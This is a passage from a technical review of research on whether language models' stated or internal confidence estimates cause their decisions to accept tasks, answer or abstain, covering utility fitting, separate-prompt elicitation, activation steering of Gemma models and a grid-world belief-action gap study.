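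Since nobody knows a model's utility function, the researchers inferred one from its decisions. At each level of profit, a rational agent should accept contracts when its estimated chance of success is above some threshold and decline the rest. For each level from −$8 to +$8, the researchers found the threshold that matched the most decisions. These thresholds matched nearly all of each model's decisions.

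At the threshold p_T(w), the agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

p_T(w) × u(w+1) + (1 − p_T(w)) × u(w−1) = u(w)

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the other values can then be calculated from the thresholds one at a time. For example, a threshold of 0.8 at zero profit gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. Losing a dollar then matters four times as much as gaining one. If the threshold is also 0.8 at a profit of $1, u(2) is 1.25, so the second dollar adds a quarter as much as the first.

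Barkan and colleagues measured this risk aversion as −u″(w)/u′(w). It was positive for every model at every level of profit. For most models it was roughly constant down to a loss of $2 and lower at larger losses. They see a weak resemblance to prospect theory, a psychological account in which people become more willing to gamble when they are losing.

The close match between thresholds and decisions calls for caution because the thresholds were fitted and checked on the same decisions. A model that accepts 95% of contracts will also match any threshold below all its estimates 95% of the time, whatever those estimates are. Some groups were also tiny. For example, a model can reach −$8 only by accepting and failing the first eight contracts, which is possible in just two of the 512 sequences. The match is most informative for models that accepted about half of the contracts, because always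 guessing "accept" would be right only about half the time for them.

Barkan and colleagues also point out that every fitted utility function rises with profit, as a rational agent's should. However, their method guarantees this. The indifference equation can be rearranged as

u(w+1) − u(w) = [(1 − p_T(w)) / p_T(w)] × [u(w) − u(w−1)]

and the first fraction is positive for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Because the scale makes the step from u(0) to u(1) positive, every other step must be positive too. A model whose decisions had nothing to do with its estimates would have passed this test as well.

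An agent that accepts contracts only when its stated estimate is above 0.8 may seem risk-averse because it dislikes losses, or because it acts as if its "80%" meant something nearer to 50%. Its decisions would be the same in either case. The prompt also pushed towards caution by telling models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as evidence of overconfidence. Whatever its cause, a high threshold partly makes up for inflated estimates, as the 0.8 threshold did for estimator B in the ten-task example.

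### Why acceptance fell more than the estimates

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates over the nine contracts, kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate, and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only somewhat less overconfident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. Many of the other large models also cut their acceptance rates far more than their estimates.

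Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones, so its extra profit must have come from accepting fewer contracts. With half of the problems solvable, the expected profit per contract is

0.5 × (share of solvable problems accepted) − 0.5 × (share of unsolvable problems accepted)

A model that accepts every problem earns zero, however well its estimates rank the problems. If it instead accepts 70% of the solvable problems and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns $0.20 per contract.

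A model can accept far fewer contracts after a small drop in its estimates and still be following them. Suppose a model accepts any contract it rates above 0.80, and it rates 60 contracts at 0.82 and 40 at 0.92. It accepts all 100. If failures then lower every estimate by 0.05, the 60 lower-rated contracts drop below the threshold and acceptance falls to 40%. Barkan and colleagues explain their results this way, arguing that the models were risk averse, so a modest drop in confidence was enough to make them decline many contracts.

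Alternatively, the threshold could rise while the estimates stay the same. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 in the same example would also reduce acceptance to 40%. Stated estimates would then predict later decisions poorly unless an observer also knew how many failures the model had seen.

The fitted thresholds support the first explanation, since they matched nearly all decisions and risk aversion did not increase after heavy losses. They don't fully rule out the second, because the researchers grouped decisions by profit. The zero-profit group therefore contains every first contract as well as later ones where gains and losses had cancelled out. Fitting a separate threshold for each contract number would show more directly whether experience changes how a model uses its estimates.

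### Estimate and decision in one reply

The main objection to this experiment is that each reply had to give the likelihood of success as a percentage and, immediately after it, the decision. Having written "85%", a model may write "yes" because that is how such a sentence normally continues, so the estimate would affect the choice only because the researchers asked for it. Or a model that already leans towards accepting may write a number that fits. In either case, the estimates would predict decisions very well in the experiment, but we would still not know how the model decides when nobody asks for an estimate.

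Barkan and colleagues reply that the stated estimates strongly predicted the decisions, and that the decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. They take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. But a strong match would also occur if the objection were correct, and the rising utility functions were certain to appear. The results show that the estimates and decisions agree within one answer, but testing the objection would require asking for the estimate in one conversation and offering the contract in another.

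Economists have found in experiments with people that asking for a belief can change the choice that follows. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking language models for a probability and a decision in separate conversations. The models read about a patient and either gave the probability of a condition or chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The study tested four model configurations on four medical tasks, making 16 combinations.

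In nine of them, the decisions clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Six more were compatible with this pattern, and one, Llama-4 Scout on the fever task, went against it. The link therefore mostly held after the separation.

The probabilities did not capture everything behind the decisions, though. In all 16 combinations, the model's decision helped predict who was actually ill even among patients given the same probability. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% to 6% for the others. Some of this improvement may be due to noise, because if a model's stated probability varies from one reply to the next, a separate decision will add information even when both come from the same underlying judgement.

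Kumaran and colleagues also found that confidence measured in a separate pass predicted which questions a model later declined.

Even when a model is asked for its confidence and its decision together, the two may not match. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models hardly ever abstained, even at the highest penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, their decisions matched the rule in only 12% to 62% of cases when the penalty was 10 or more. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost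 no difference.

GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was still useful. When the researchers applied the rule to it afterwards, the model's average score at high penalties improved from −0.54 to −0.09, with points divided by 1 + λ.

Several differences could explain why Barkan's models were selective and Wang's were not. Wang and colleagues asked for a "best answer" along with a confidence level, which encourages a model to answer first and rate itself later, and their models never saw the results of earlier choices. The payoffs also matter, because a model that states 80% and answers is following the rule when the penalty equals the reward, but making a mistake when the penalty is more than four times the reward. Barkan and colleagues never changed their payoffs, so they could not see whether a model's threshold would change with them, as a real utility function would predict. In the earlier example,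 the agent's threshold was 0.8. If it keeps that threshold when it is already down $1, then u(−2) = −20, so it should demand a 95% chance of success if the penalty doubles to $2.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared stated beliefs about risk with decisions in three tasks. Most models made similar decisions when they stated similar beliefs, but Grok 4's decisions varied noticeably more in two of the tasks.

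### One degree of belief across many prompts

A stronger test is whether one underlying belief can account for a model's answers to many separate questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran this test with nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a social deduction game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments.

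The models received 16 prompts for every case. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating or a range, and 13 asked for a decision. Most decision prompts came in equivalent sets. For example, a model might have to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, decide whether to screen if missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test, or decide whether to accept a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. The correct answer to all three is "yes" when the probability of disease, p, is above 20%. For the bet, the expected gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2.

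Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has a single hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies randomly around z, and the chance of a "yes" to decision j is

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The constants α and β differ between prompts, but β is always positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For example, with α = 2.8 and β = 2, the model says yes 4% of the time when z is 0.05, half the time when z is about 0.2, and 94% of the time when z is 0.5.

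To test the idea, they estimated z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and predicted the answers to the probability questions. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two hidden beliefs per case, or more flexible curves, hardly improved them.

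A single stated probability predicted which tasks an agent accepted almost as well as all the other answers combined. For the best models, it kept over 90% of the predictive power above chance. For example, if the full set of answers ranked 90% of pairs correctly, and chance is 50%, keeping 90% of the gain would mean that the probability alone ranked 86% correctly.

Wording also affected the weaker models, which often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Their answers across wordings still rose and fell with a common belief, but they didn't apply the stated thresholds accurately. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model for which Smolin and Wilder plotted thresholds, came closest to following the instructions, and wording made little difference to its answers.

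These results partly address the objection about joint elicitation, because the stated estimates and the decisions came from separate prompts. They also suggest that Wang's findings may not hold for newer and stronger models, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. However, Smolin and Wilder studied beliefs about patients, players and experiments, and an agent's estimate of its own success could behave differently. The models also made each decision in a single answer, without using tools or working through several steps.

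The apparent shared belief may partly reflect the cases themselves. A 70-year-old with diabetes has a higher risk of kidney disease than a healthy 30-year-old, and a model that works this out afresh for every prompt will give matching answers. Its behaviour would then be predictable even if it didn't use a stored estimate to make decisions.

### What a stated number reports

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two views of what a credence is. On the mentalist view, a credence is a real state inside the agent that helps, along with the agent's desires, to cause its actions. On the behaviourist view, it is a quantity an observer can work out from the agent's consistent choices, whatever happens inside the agent. An agent whose choices fit a set of probabilities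 has credences in the behaviourist sense but may lack them in the mentalist sense.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean a mental state, because they want to know whether models are honest about their internal states. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have such mental states, but find the evidence inconclusive.

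Even if the states exist, a stated number may be a poor guide to them. A model picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so a reply of "70%" is only one of several it could have given. Asking many times and averaging helps, but the average depends on temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose a model's next word can only be "70%" or "90%", with internal scores of 1 and 0. At temperature T, it writes "70%" with probability

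e^(1/T) / (e^(1/T) + 1)

which is 0.73 at a temperature of 1. Its average stated estimate is then about 75%. At a temperature of 0.5 the average is 72%, and at 2 it is 78%, though nothing in the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual setting in training, and sampling from the full distribution. They add that we would still need a reason to think the resulting average reflects the model's credence.

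The randomness is a less serious problem than the possibility that the model is imitating people. Smolin and Wilder treat noisy numbers as imperfect measurements of z, and such measurements can still be informative. But a model trained on human text may state the number a sensible person would state, and make the choice that person would make, without either reflecting an estimate of its own. For a similar reason, Keeling and Street set aside models' reports about themselves as evidence for credences. In the contract experiment, such imitation could produce nearly everything Barkan and colleagues observed, including the caution after failures.

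One of Smolin and Wilder's experiments tests more directly whether stated probabilities reflect a state of the particular model. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times without giving a number, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case. Answers given after the same reasoning also generally predicted each other better than answers given after different reasoning about the same case. The reasoning text can explain this, but features of the patient or the game can't, because they were identical each time. The estimate may therefore exist mainly in what the model has written, which for an agent would include its earlier notes and plans.

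## Whether changing a model's confidence changes its choice to answer or abstain

In the contract experiment and similar studies, researchers compared models' estimates with their choices, but they did not change the estimates to see whether the choices would change too. Kumaran and colleagues tried to do this in a four-phase experiment with multiple-choice questions that a model could decline to answer.

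| Phase | Model's options | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | Four answers | Measured the model's confidence in its answer |
| Free abstention | Four answers or abstain | Checked whether the earlier confidence predicted abstention |
| Activation steering | Four answers or abstain | Added a "high-confidence" or "low-confidence" vector to the activations |
| Instructed thresholds | Four answers or abstain | Told the model how confident it had to be to answer |

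The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Another language model wrote three wrong options for each question. The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 questions. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results apply to models that abstain fairly often.

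### Confidence without an option to abstain

In the first phase, the model had to write a single digit from 1 to 4. The researchers took the probability it gave to each digit and rescaled these probabilities to fit its accuracy on a separate set of questions. If the model's internal score for option i is zᵢ, its calibrated confidence in that option is

Cᵢ = e^(zᵢ/τ) / (e^(z₁/τ) + e^(z₂/τ) + e^(z₃/τ) + e^(z₄/τ))

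where τ is a constant for each model. For GPT-4o, τ was 4.1. Suppose one option has a score of 4 and the other three have 0. Without rescaling, the confidence in the top option would be 95%, and with it, 47%. The rescaling never changes which option has the highest probability.

This number is the answer probability that studies of question answering often use, not a stated or probed estimate. The prompt didn't mention abstaining, so the number can't reflect an instruction to be cautious.

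### Free abstention

The researchers then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. In the prompt, they falsely warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, and told it to choose 5 if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything, but abstaining reduced its number of right answers from 637 to 300.

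To describe how confidence related to abstention, the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T₅₀) / s))

C is the confidence from the first phase. T₅₀, the indifference point, is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. The softness s describes how gradually abstention falls around that point as confidence rises. For GPT-4o, the reported indifference point is about 77% and the softness about 20 percentage points. The model therefore abstains 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 73% of the time at 57% confidence and 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 27% of the time at 97% confidence. With a strict cutoff at 77%, it would always abstain at 57% confidence and never at 97%.

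The indifference point depends on which other predictors the formula includes. When confidence is the only predictor, the indifference point is 2.746 / 4.871 ≈ 56%, and the shift from abstaining to answering is just as gradual. The evidence that abstention falls as confidence rises is therefore stronger than the evidence for a threshold of 77%.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B | Gemma 3 27B |
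|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 56.6% | 82.0% | 43.8% | 27.2% |
| Indifference point | 77% | 74% | 68% | 38% |
| Softness (percentage points) | 20 | 18 | 22 | 18 |

The indifference points are hard to compare across models because the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities by a different amount. For DeepSeek, for example, the rescaling parameter τ was 29.3.

Difficulty alone might explain why low confidence goes with abstention, so the formula also included each question's difficulty (how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options shuffled), how closely Wikipedia text matched it, and ten numbers summarizing its meaning. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. For Gemma, difficulty still had a clear effect of its own. The ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the full description of the questions'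 meaning, so a model could still be following a rule that these numbers miss, such as "be careful with questions about minor awards".

### Steering Gemma's activations

To test whether confidence causes the choice, the researchers used activation steering on Gemma, the model whose activations they could edit. They built the steering vector from questions in the free-abstention format, using the margin between answering and abstaining:

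m = (highest confidence in any answer) − (confidence in abstaining)

The confidence vectors came from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high margins and 25 with low ones. Both groups had a similar mix of answer digits. Subtracting the low-margin group's average activations from the high-margin group's gave the high-confidence vector, and reversing its sign gave the low-confidence one.

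The researchers then added these vectors, at several strengths, while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These two figures are averages over layers 30 to 40, near the middle of the network.

The effect is large, and general damage to the model doesn't explain it. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering. It had been 55.1% in the first phase, when Gemma had to answer every question, and random guessing would give 25%.

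### How much of the effect went through confidence

Steering could change how often a model abstains by changing its confidence or by changing the level of confidence at which it answers. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these two mechanisms with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect occurs through an intermediate quantity.

The confidence route was measured by the change in the margin m on each question. The change in the decision rule was measured by fitting two curves relating answer confidence to abstention, one with steering and one without, and taking the difference between them at the same confidence. The change in margin accounted for 67.1% of the total effect and the change in the decision rule for 26.2%.

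The analysis also found a direct effect of steering, equal to about 39% of the total, that neither route explained. The three percentages add up to about 132% rather than 100% because the effects are calculated on a logistic scale, where they don't simply add. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but consider the relative sizes meaningful.

### Instructed thresholds

In the last phase, the prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above a threshold T, and otherwise abstain by choosing 5. T ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. All four models abstained more as T rose. At a given threshold, they tended to abstain on questions where their first-phase confidence had been low.

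The models didn't follow the thresholds exactly. For GPT-4o, the fitted threshold at which it would abstain half the time was

T₅₀ = 1.80 × C − 97.6

with confidence and threshold both in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, whereas a model that obeyed the instruction and used this confidence would give 80%. Below about 54% confidence, the formula predicts that GPT-4o will usually abstain even with a threshold of zero, when the prompt gives it no reason to.

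| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in T₅₀ per point of confidence | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 0.66 |
| T₅₀ at 80% confidence | 46% | 76% | 67% | 54% |

Gemma's result also depends on the wording of the prompt. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. So Gemma can follow a threshold, but the experiment doesn't show that it usually would.

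### Confidence measured after a decision

The researchers measured the models' confidence again during the threshold phase, using the highest probability among the four answers as the measure. For GPT-4o, they compared how abstention varied with the threshold and with each measure of confidence.

| Confidence measured | Correlation of abstention with threshold | Correlation of abstention with confidence |
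|---|---|---|
| Before abstention was possible | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Under the threshold instruction | 0.11 | −0.91 |

With the earlier measure, the threshold and confidence mattered about equally, as we would expect if the model compared the two. With the later measure, confidence predicted abstention almost perfectly and the threshold seemed to matter little. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the later confidence already reflects the decision.

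This is partly because the five options' probabilities add up to 1. If abstaining has a probability of 0.7, no answer can have more than 0.3, so a low "confidence" may mean only that the model is about to abstain. Someone who used the later measure to study why models abstain would conclude that confidence explains nearly everything and that the instructions are irrelevant, even though the instructions changed the behaviour.

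Confidence should therefore be measured before the model sees the option to abstain or any instruction about when to use it. Likewise, an agent should rate its chance of success before a prompt tells it to hand over risky jobs, because a rating given afterwards may already reflect its decision to hand over.

### Confidence or abstention?

The mediation analysis has the same problem because it measures confidence at the same moment as the choice. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it answered whenever the margin m was positive and abstained whenever m was negative. The analysis therefore treats m as a cause of the choice, even though m defines the choice.

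Without steering, Gemma's highest answer confidence averaged 0.37 and its confidence in abstaining averaged 0.25, a margin of 0.12. Each unit of steering changed the margin by about 0.11, so low-confidence steering at a strength of 2 would lower the average margin to 0.12 − 0.22 = −0.10, and Gemma would abstain. But any intervention that made Gemma write "5" more often would have to lower this margin, even if it had nothing to do with confidence, such as a prompt that said "always choose 5". The 67.1% therefore can't show that steering worked by changing the model's estimate of being right.

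The steering vector has a similar weakness.

| Average in the questions used to build the vector | High margin | Low margin |
|---|---|---|
| Highest answer confidence | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Confidence in abstaining | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.52 | 0.02 |

In the low-margin group, Gemma had come close to abstaining. The difference between the groups could therefore contain a tendency to abstain as well as low confidence, and adding more of that tendency would produce more abstentions. Most of the gap in margin (0.35 of 0.50) comes from confidence in the answers, which supports the researchers' interpretation. They chose the free-abstention format to steer confidence in the form that the model uses when deciding, but this choice makes it hard to tell whether the abstentions come from low confidence or from the tendency to abstain.

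The experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's activations strongly controls whether the model abstains, and that shifting the activations along it doesn't destroy the model's ability to answer. It leaves open whether the direction represents the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right.

### Stated confidence and activations before the answer

After the no-abstention phase, the researchers showed each model its answer in a separate prompt and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels. These ratings were worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they predicted later abstention about as well. The lower half of the table shows how well a formula predicts abstention, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average abstention rate.

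| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness: stated confidence | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| AUROC for correctness: calibrated confidence | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Fit to abstention: question features only | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.084 |
| … with calibrated confidence | 0.153 | 0.191 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| … with stated confidence | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
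| … with both | 0.215 | 0.233 | 0.155 | 0.207 |

For every model, the ratings and answer probabilities together predicted abstention better than either did alone. The ratings must therefore contain information about the coming choice that the answer probabilities don't. That information has little to do with whether the answer is correct. Gemma's ratings were barely better than chance at identifying its correct answers, but they predicted when it would abstain better than its answer probabilities did.

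Kumaran and colleagues also examined Gemma's activations just before it answered in the no-abstention phase. Probes could partly predict both confidence measures from these activations, and adding one measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. The researchers suggest that both measures only partly reflect a richer internal state.

The activations were no better than calibrated confidence at predicting whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of at most 0.59. But after the researchers removed what the two confidence measures could explain, the activations still predicted Gemma's later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for the question's difficulty, its meaning and the available Wikipedia text barely reduced this AUROC. The researchers say they don't know what extra information the activations contain. It might be a form of confidence that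 neither measure picks up, or a tendency to abstain from certain questions for other reasons. If it is such a tendency, the steering vector could be acting on it.

### Steering with a vector from before the choice

A follow-up by the same lead author comes closer to separating confidence from abstention. Kumaran tested eight models, including four that reason before answering. Stated confidence predicted the later decision to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The pattern also held with a neutral prompt that left out the warning to be careful.

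This gap alone doesn't show that the ratings measure something other than correctness. If a model commits to every answer it rates above 70%, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, even if the ratings are inaccurate. For the four models that didn't reason first, Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that calibrated confidence could predict. The remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for the later decision and 0.49 for correctness. He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects "commit-readiness", the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

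A consistently mistaken estimate of being right would give the same result. Suppose a model rates a wrong answer at 90% because the name in it looks familiar, and later commits to the answer for the same reason. The estimate would then predict the model's decision but not whether the answer is correct. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence, so the disagreement is partly about what to call it. The name matters little for predicting what a model will do, but it matters for deciding how to train the model. Correcting a mistaken estimate would require better feedback about the model's accuracy, while changing its readiness to commit might require changing how training rewards caution.

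The follow-up also steered Gemma 4 31B with a vector built from activations recorded before any mention of abstaining. Kumaran took the difference between the 100 answers with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest, and then removed the part it shared with a similar vector v₂ for calibrated confidence:

v₁′ = v₁ − (v₁ · u) u, where u = v₂ / ‖v₂‖

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. At 0.4, the subtraction leaves √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 92% of the vector's length, so most of the vector was specific to stated confidence. In Gemma 3 the similarity was about 0.80, and he judged that what remained after the subtraction would be too hard to interpret.

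Steering Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence made it abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already rarely abstained. The part of v₂ that was specific to calibrated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. The format used to build these vectors had no abstention option, so the vectors can't come directly from a margin between answering and abstaining.

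But even from these activations, a probe could already predict whether Gemma 4 would later abstain. Right after the answer, the AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was right. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared as the model processed the options and its answer, before anyone asked it to decide.

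Measuring an estimate early therefore keeps the abstention instruction from affecting it, but the estimate may still reflect the model's coming choice to answer or abstain. Because low ratings predict abstention, the low-rated group probably contained more questions that Gemma 4 would later decline than the high-rated group did, so the vector could still carry a tendency to abstain.

### What a cleaner test would need

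The original steering experiment used only questions that the model had answered, but it built its vector from the margin between answering and abstaining. The follow-up recorded activations before abstaining was an option, but it didn't match the groups on what the model later decided. A better vector could be built with both precautions, by comparing high- and low-confidence activations recorded before any mention of abstaining, using only questions the model later answered. The direction that best predicts whether the model will answer or abstain should also be removed from the vector.

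The experimenter would also need a measure of confidence that doesn't come from the choice itself. For example, they could add the same vector while the model rates its answer or decides how much to bet on it, in a prompt without an abstention option. The ratings and bets should fall if the vector lowers confidence, but they might not change if it only encourages abstention.

Reversing the rule would be even more informative. The prompt could ask the model to submit only the answers it doubts, so that a teacher can check them, and to withhold the ones it is sure of. A vector that lowers confidence should then make the model submit more answers, while one that directly increases withholding would make it submit fewer. The usual instruction doesn't separate these two explanations because both predict more abstention.

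Another check is to instruct the model to use a confidence threshold of 0%. Low confidence then gives it no reason to abstain, so steering its confidence should have little effect on whether it answers. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much abstention changes from disturbing the activations without targeting confidence.

### From single answers to agents

The causal evidence comes from two Gemma models answering factual multiple-choice questions with a single digit. The four models in the original study date from 2024 and 2025, and none reasoned before answering. In a follow-up, Kumaran found the same link between ratings and decisions in models that reason first, on questions that included free-form problems from Humanity's Last Exam. However, he did not steer those models.

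Kumaran and colleagues say it is not yet known whether steering works when uncertainty builds up over a long chain of reasoning instead of at one decision point. Steering an agent is harder still, because it may have dozens of chances to continue, run another test, ask for help or stop, and each tool result can change its estimate. A vector added at one step might have no lasting effect if the next test result contradicts the altered estimate. Attempts to redirect an agent in a grid world by editing its activations have failed.

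For the same reason, a vector that makes an agent stop more often wouldn't be enough to show that its success estimate drives its choices. An agent with a lower estimate might reasonably run more tests before giving up. An experiment could apply the vector just before the agent submits a software patch, and let the agent submit, test again or hand the job to a human. If the agent tested more when testing took few resources and handed over the job more often when testing took many, the vector would be changing something the agent weighs against the resources required, as it should weigh an estimate of success. If the agent handed over the job more often regardless of the resources required, the vector would more likely be changing its tendency to give up.

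## When agents act against what they report or encode

If an agent's estimates drive its choices, its actions should fit them. Actions that conflict with an estimate the agent reports or encodes are therefore some evidence about what controls its behaviour. It is hard to show that such a conflict is real, because a researcher who misjudges the agent's beliefs or preferences will find conflicts where there are none.

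*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures such conflicts in a grid world, where the researchers know the agent's true situation and its best moves. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. At every step the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the agent has the key. The agent reasons in writing and then moves left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. For comparison, they also made the agent choose a move at each step before reasoning.

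These beliefs are about the grid, but the study tests whether information that a researcher can decode from an agent determines what the agent does. It is also unclear whether probed estimates of success determine an agent's actions.

### Defining the gap

The researchers need to know what the agent believes and prefers. To estimate its beliefs, they train probes to decode its position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together, the probes give a probability for each of the grid's 142 possible states.

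For the preferences, they work backwards from the agent's choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Their value model assigns a number g to each state, calculated from the activations the agent typically has there. It assumes that the agent picks action a with probability

P(a) = e^g(a) / (e^g(left) + e^g(right) + e^g(up) + e^g(down))

where g(a) is the value of the state that a leads to. If moving right leads to a state worth 1 and the other moves lead to states worth 0, the agent should move right e / (e + 3) ≈ 48% of the time. The researchers adjust g until the agent's actual moves are as probable as possible.

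The belief–action gap is the expected value the agent loses by not taking the best action under its decoded belief:

gap = E[g(best action)] − E[g(chosen action)]

Suppose the decoded belief gives state 1 a probability of 0.8 and state 2 a probability of 0.2. Action A is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and action B is worth the reverse. A has an expected value of 0.8 and B has an expected value of 0.2, so an agent that chooses B has a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

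Even A fails in state 2. An agent that knew the state would always get 1, which is 0.2 more than A's expected value. The researchers call this difference the value of perfect state information. It measures the loss due to uncertainty, while the gap measures the loss from choosing badly given the belief. In the example, the two add up to an expected loss of 0.8.

### What reasoning changed

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
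|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the gap fell by more than 40%, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. The probes' best estimate of the agent's position was within one cell of the truth 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% of the time afterward. The researchers conclude that reasoning can make actions fit the available information better without making the agent's beliefs about the grid more precise.

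But the gap can also shrink just because the decoded belief becomes less certain. In the two-state example, suppose the decoded probabilities change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent still chooses B. The gap falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but the value of perfect information rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which offsets half of the fall. In the experiment, a higher value of information also offset about half of the fall (0.100 of 0.199). On states that the probes had not seen in training, it offset three quarters, and the total loss barely changed, from 0.700 to 0.670. The researchers know the true state at every step, so they could repeat the calculation with it instead of the decoded belief to see how much of the improvement remains.

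The agent may still have kept track of the grid despite the blur. The probes read activations only from the last three tokens before the action, and these may mostly encode the answer the agent is about to write.

The value model's accuracy is a bigger problem. On states left out of its training, it predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. When the value model ranks another move highest in a known state, the calculation counts the agent's move as a loss, whether the agent acted against its preferences or the value model got them wrong. A badly fitted value model would therefore show a large gap even for an agent that always did what it preferred. The researchers also fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, so some of the fall in the gap may come from the second model's better fit. The researchers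 warn that the two accuracies are hard to compare, because without reasoning the agent favoured some moves much more than others.

In a separate grid with four rooms, the same kind of value model predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves. As a control, the researchers trained it on the best moves instead, using the same activations, and it predicted 96.0% of those. The activations therefore contain a clear ordering of states by how useful they are, but the agent's behaviour follows it only loosely. The researchers take this as further evidence of a gap between what the agent encodes and what it does.

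A habit of answering "right" could also explain part of the misfit. In decisions where the agent eventually moved right, it gave that move a probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. In decisions where it eventually moved up or down, the move it chose started at 0.14. This habit isn't a preference for any particular cell, so a model that only assigns values to states can't capture it. The agent would then be acting without regard to values, at least before it reasons, but the size of the gap would be a poor measure of how much value it gave up.

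### When the choice settles

To see how a choice forms, the researchers stopped the agent's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it pick a move. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. The agent changed its preferred move an average of 6.0 times per decision, and settled on its final choice a median of 49% of the way through.

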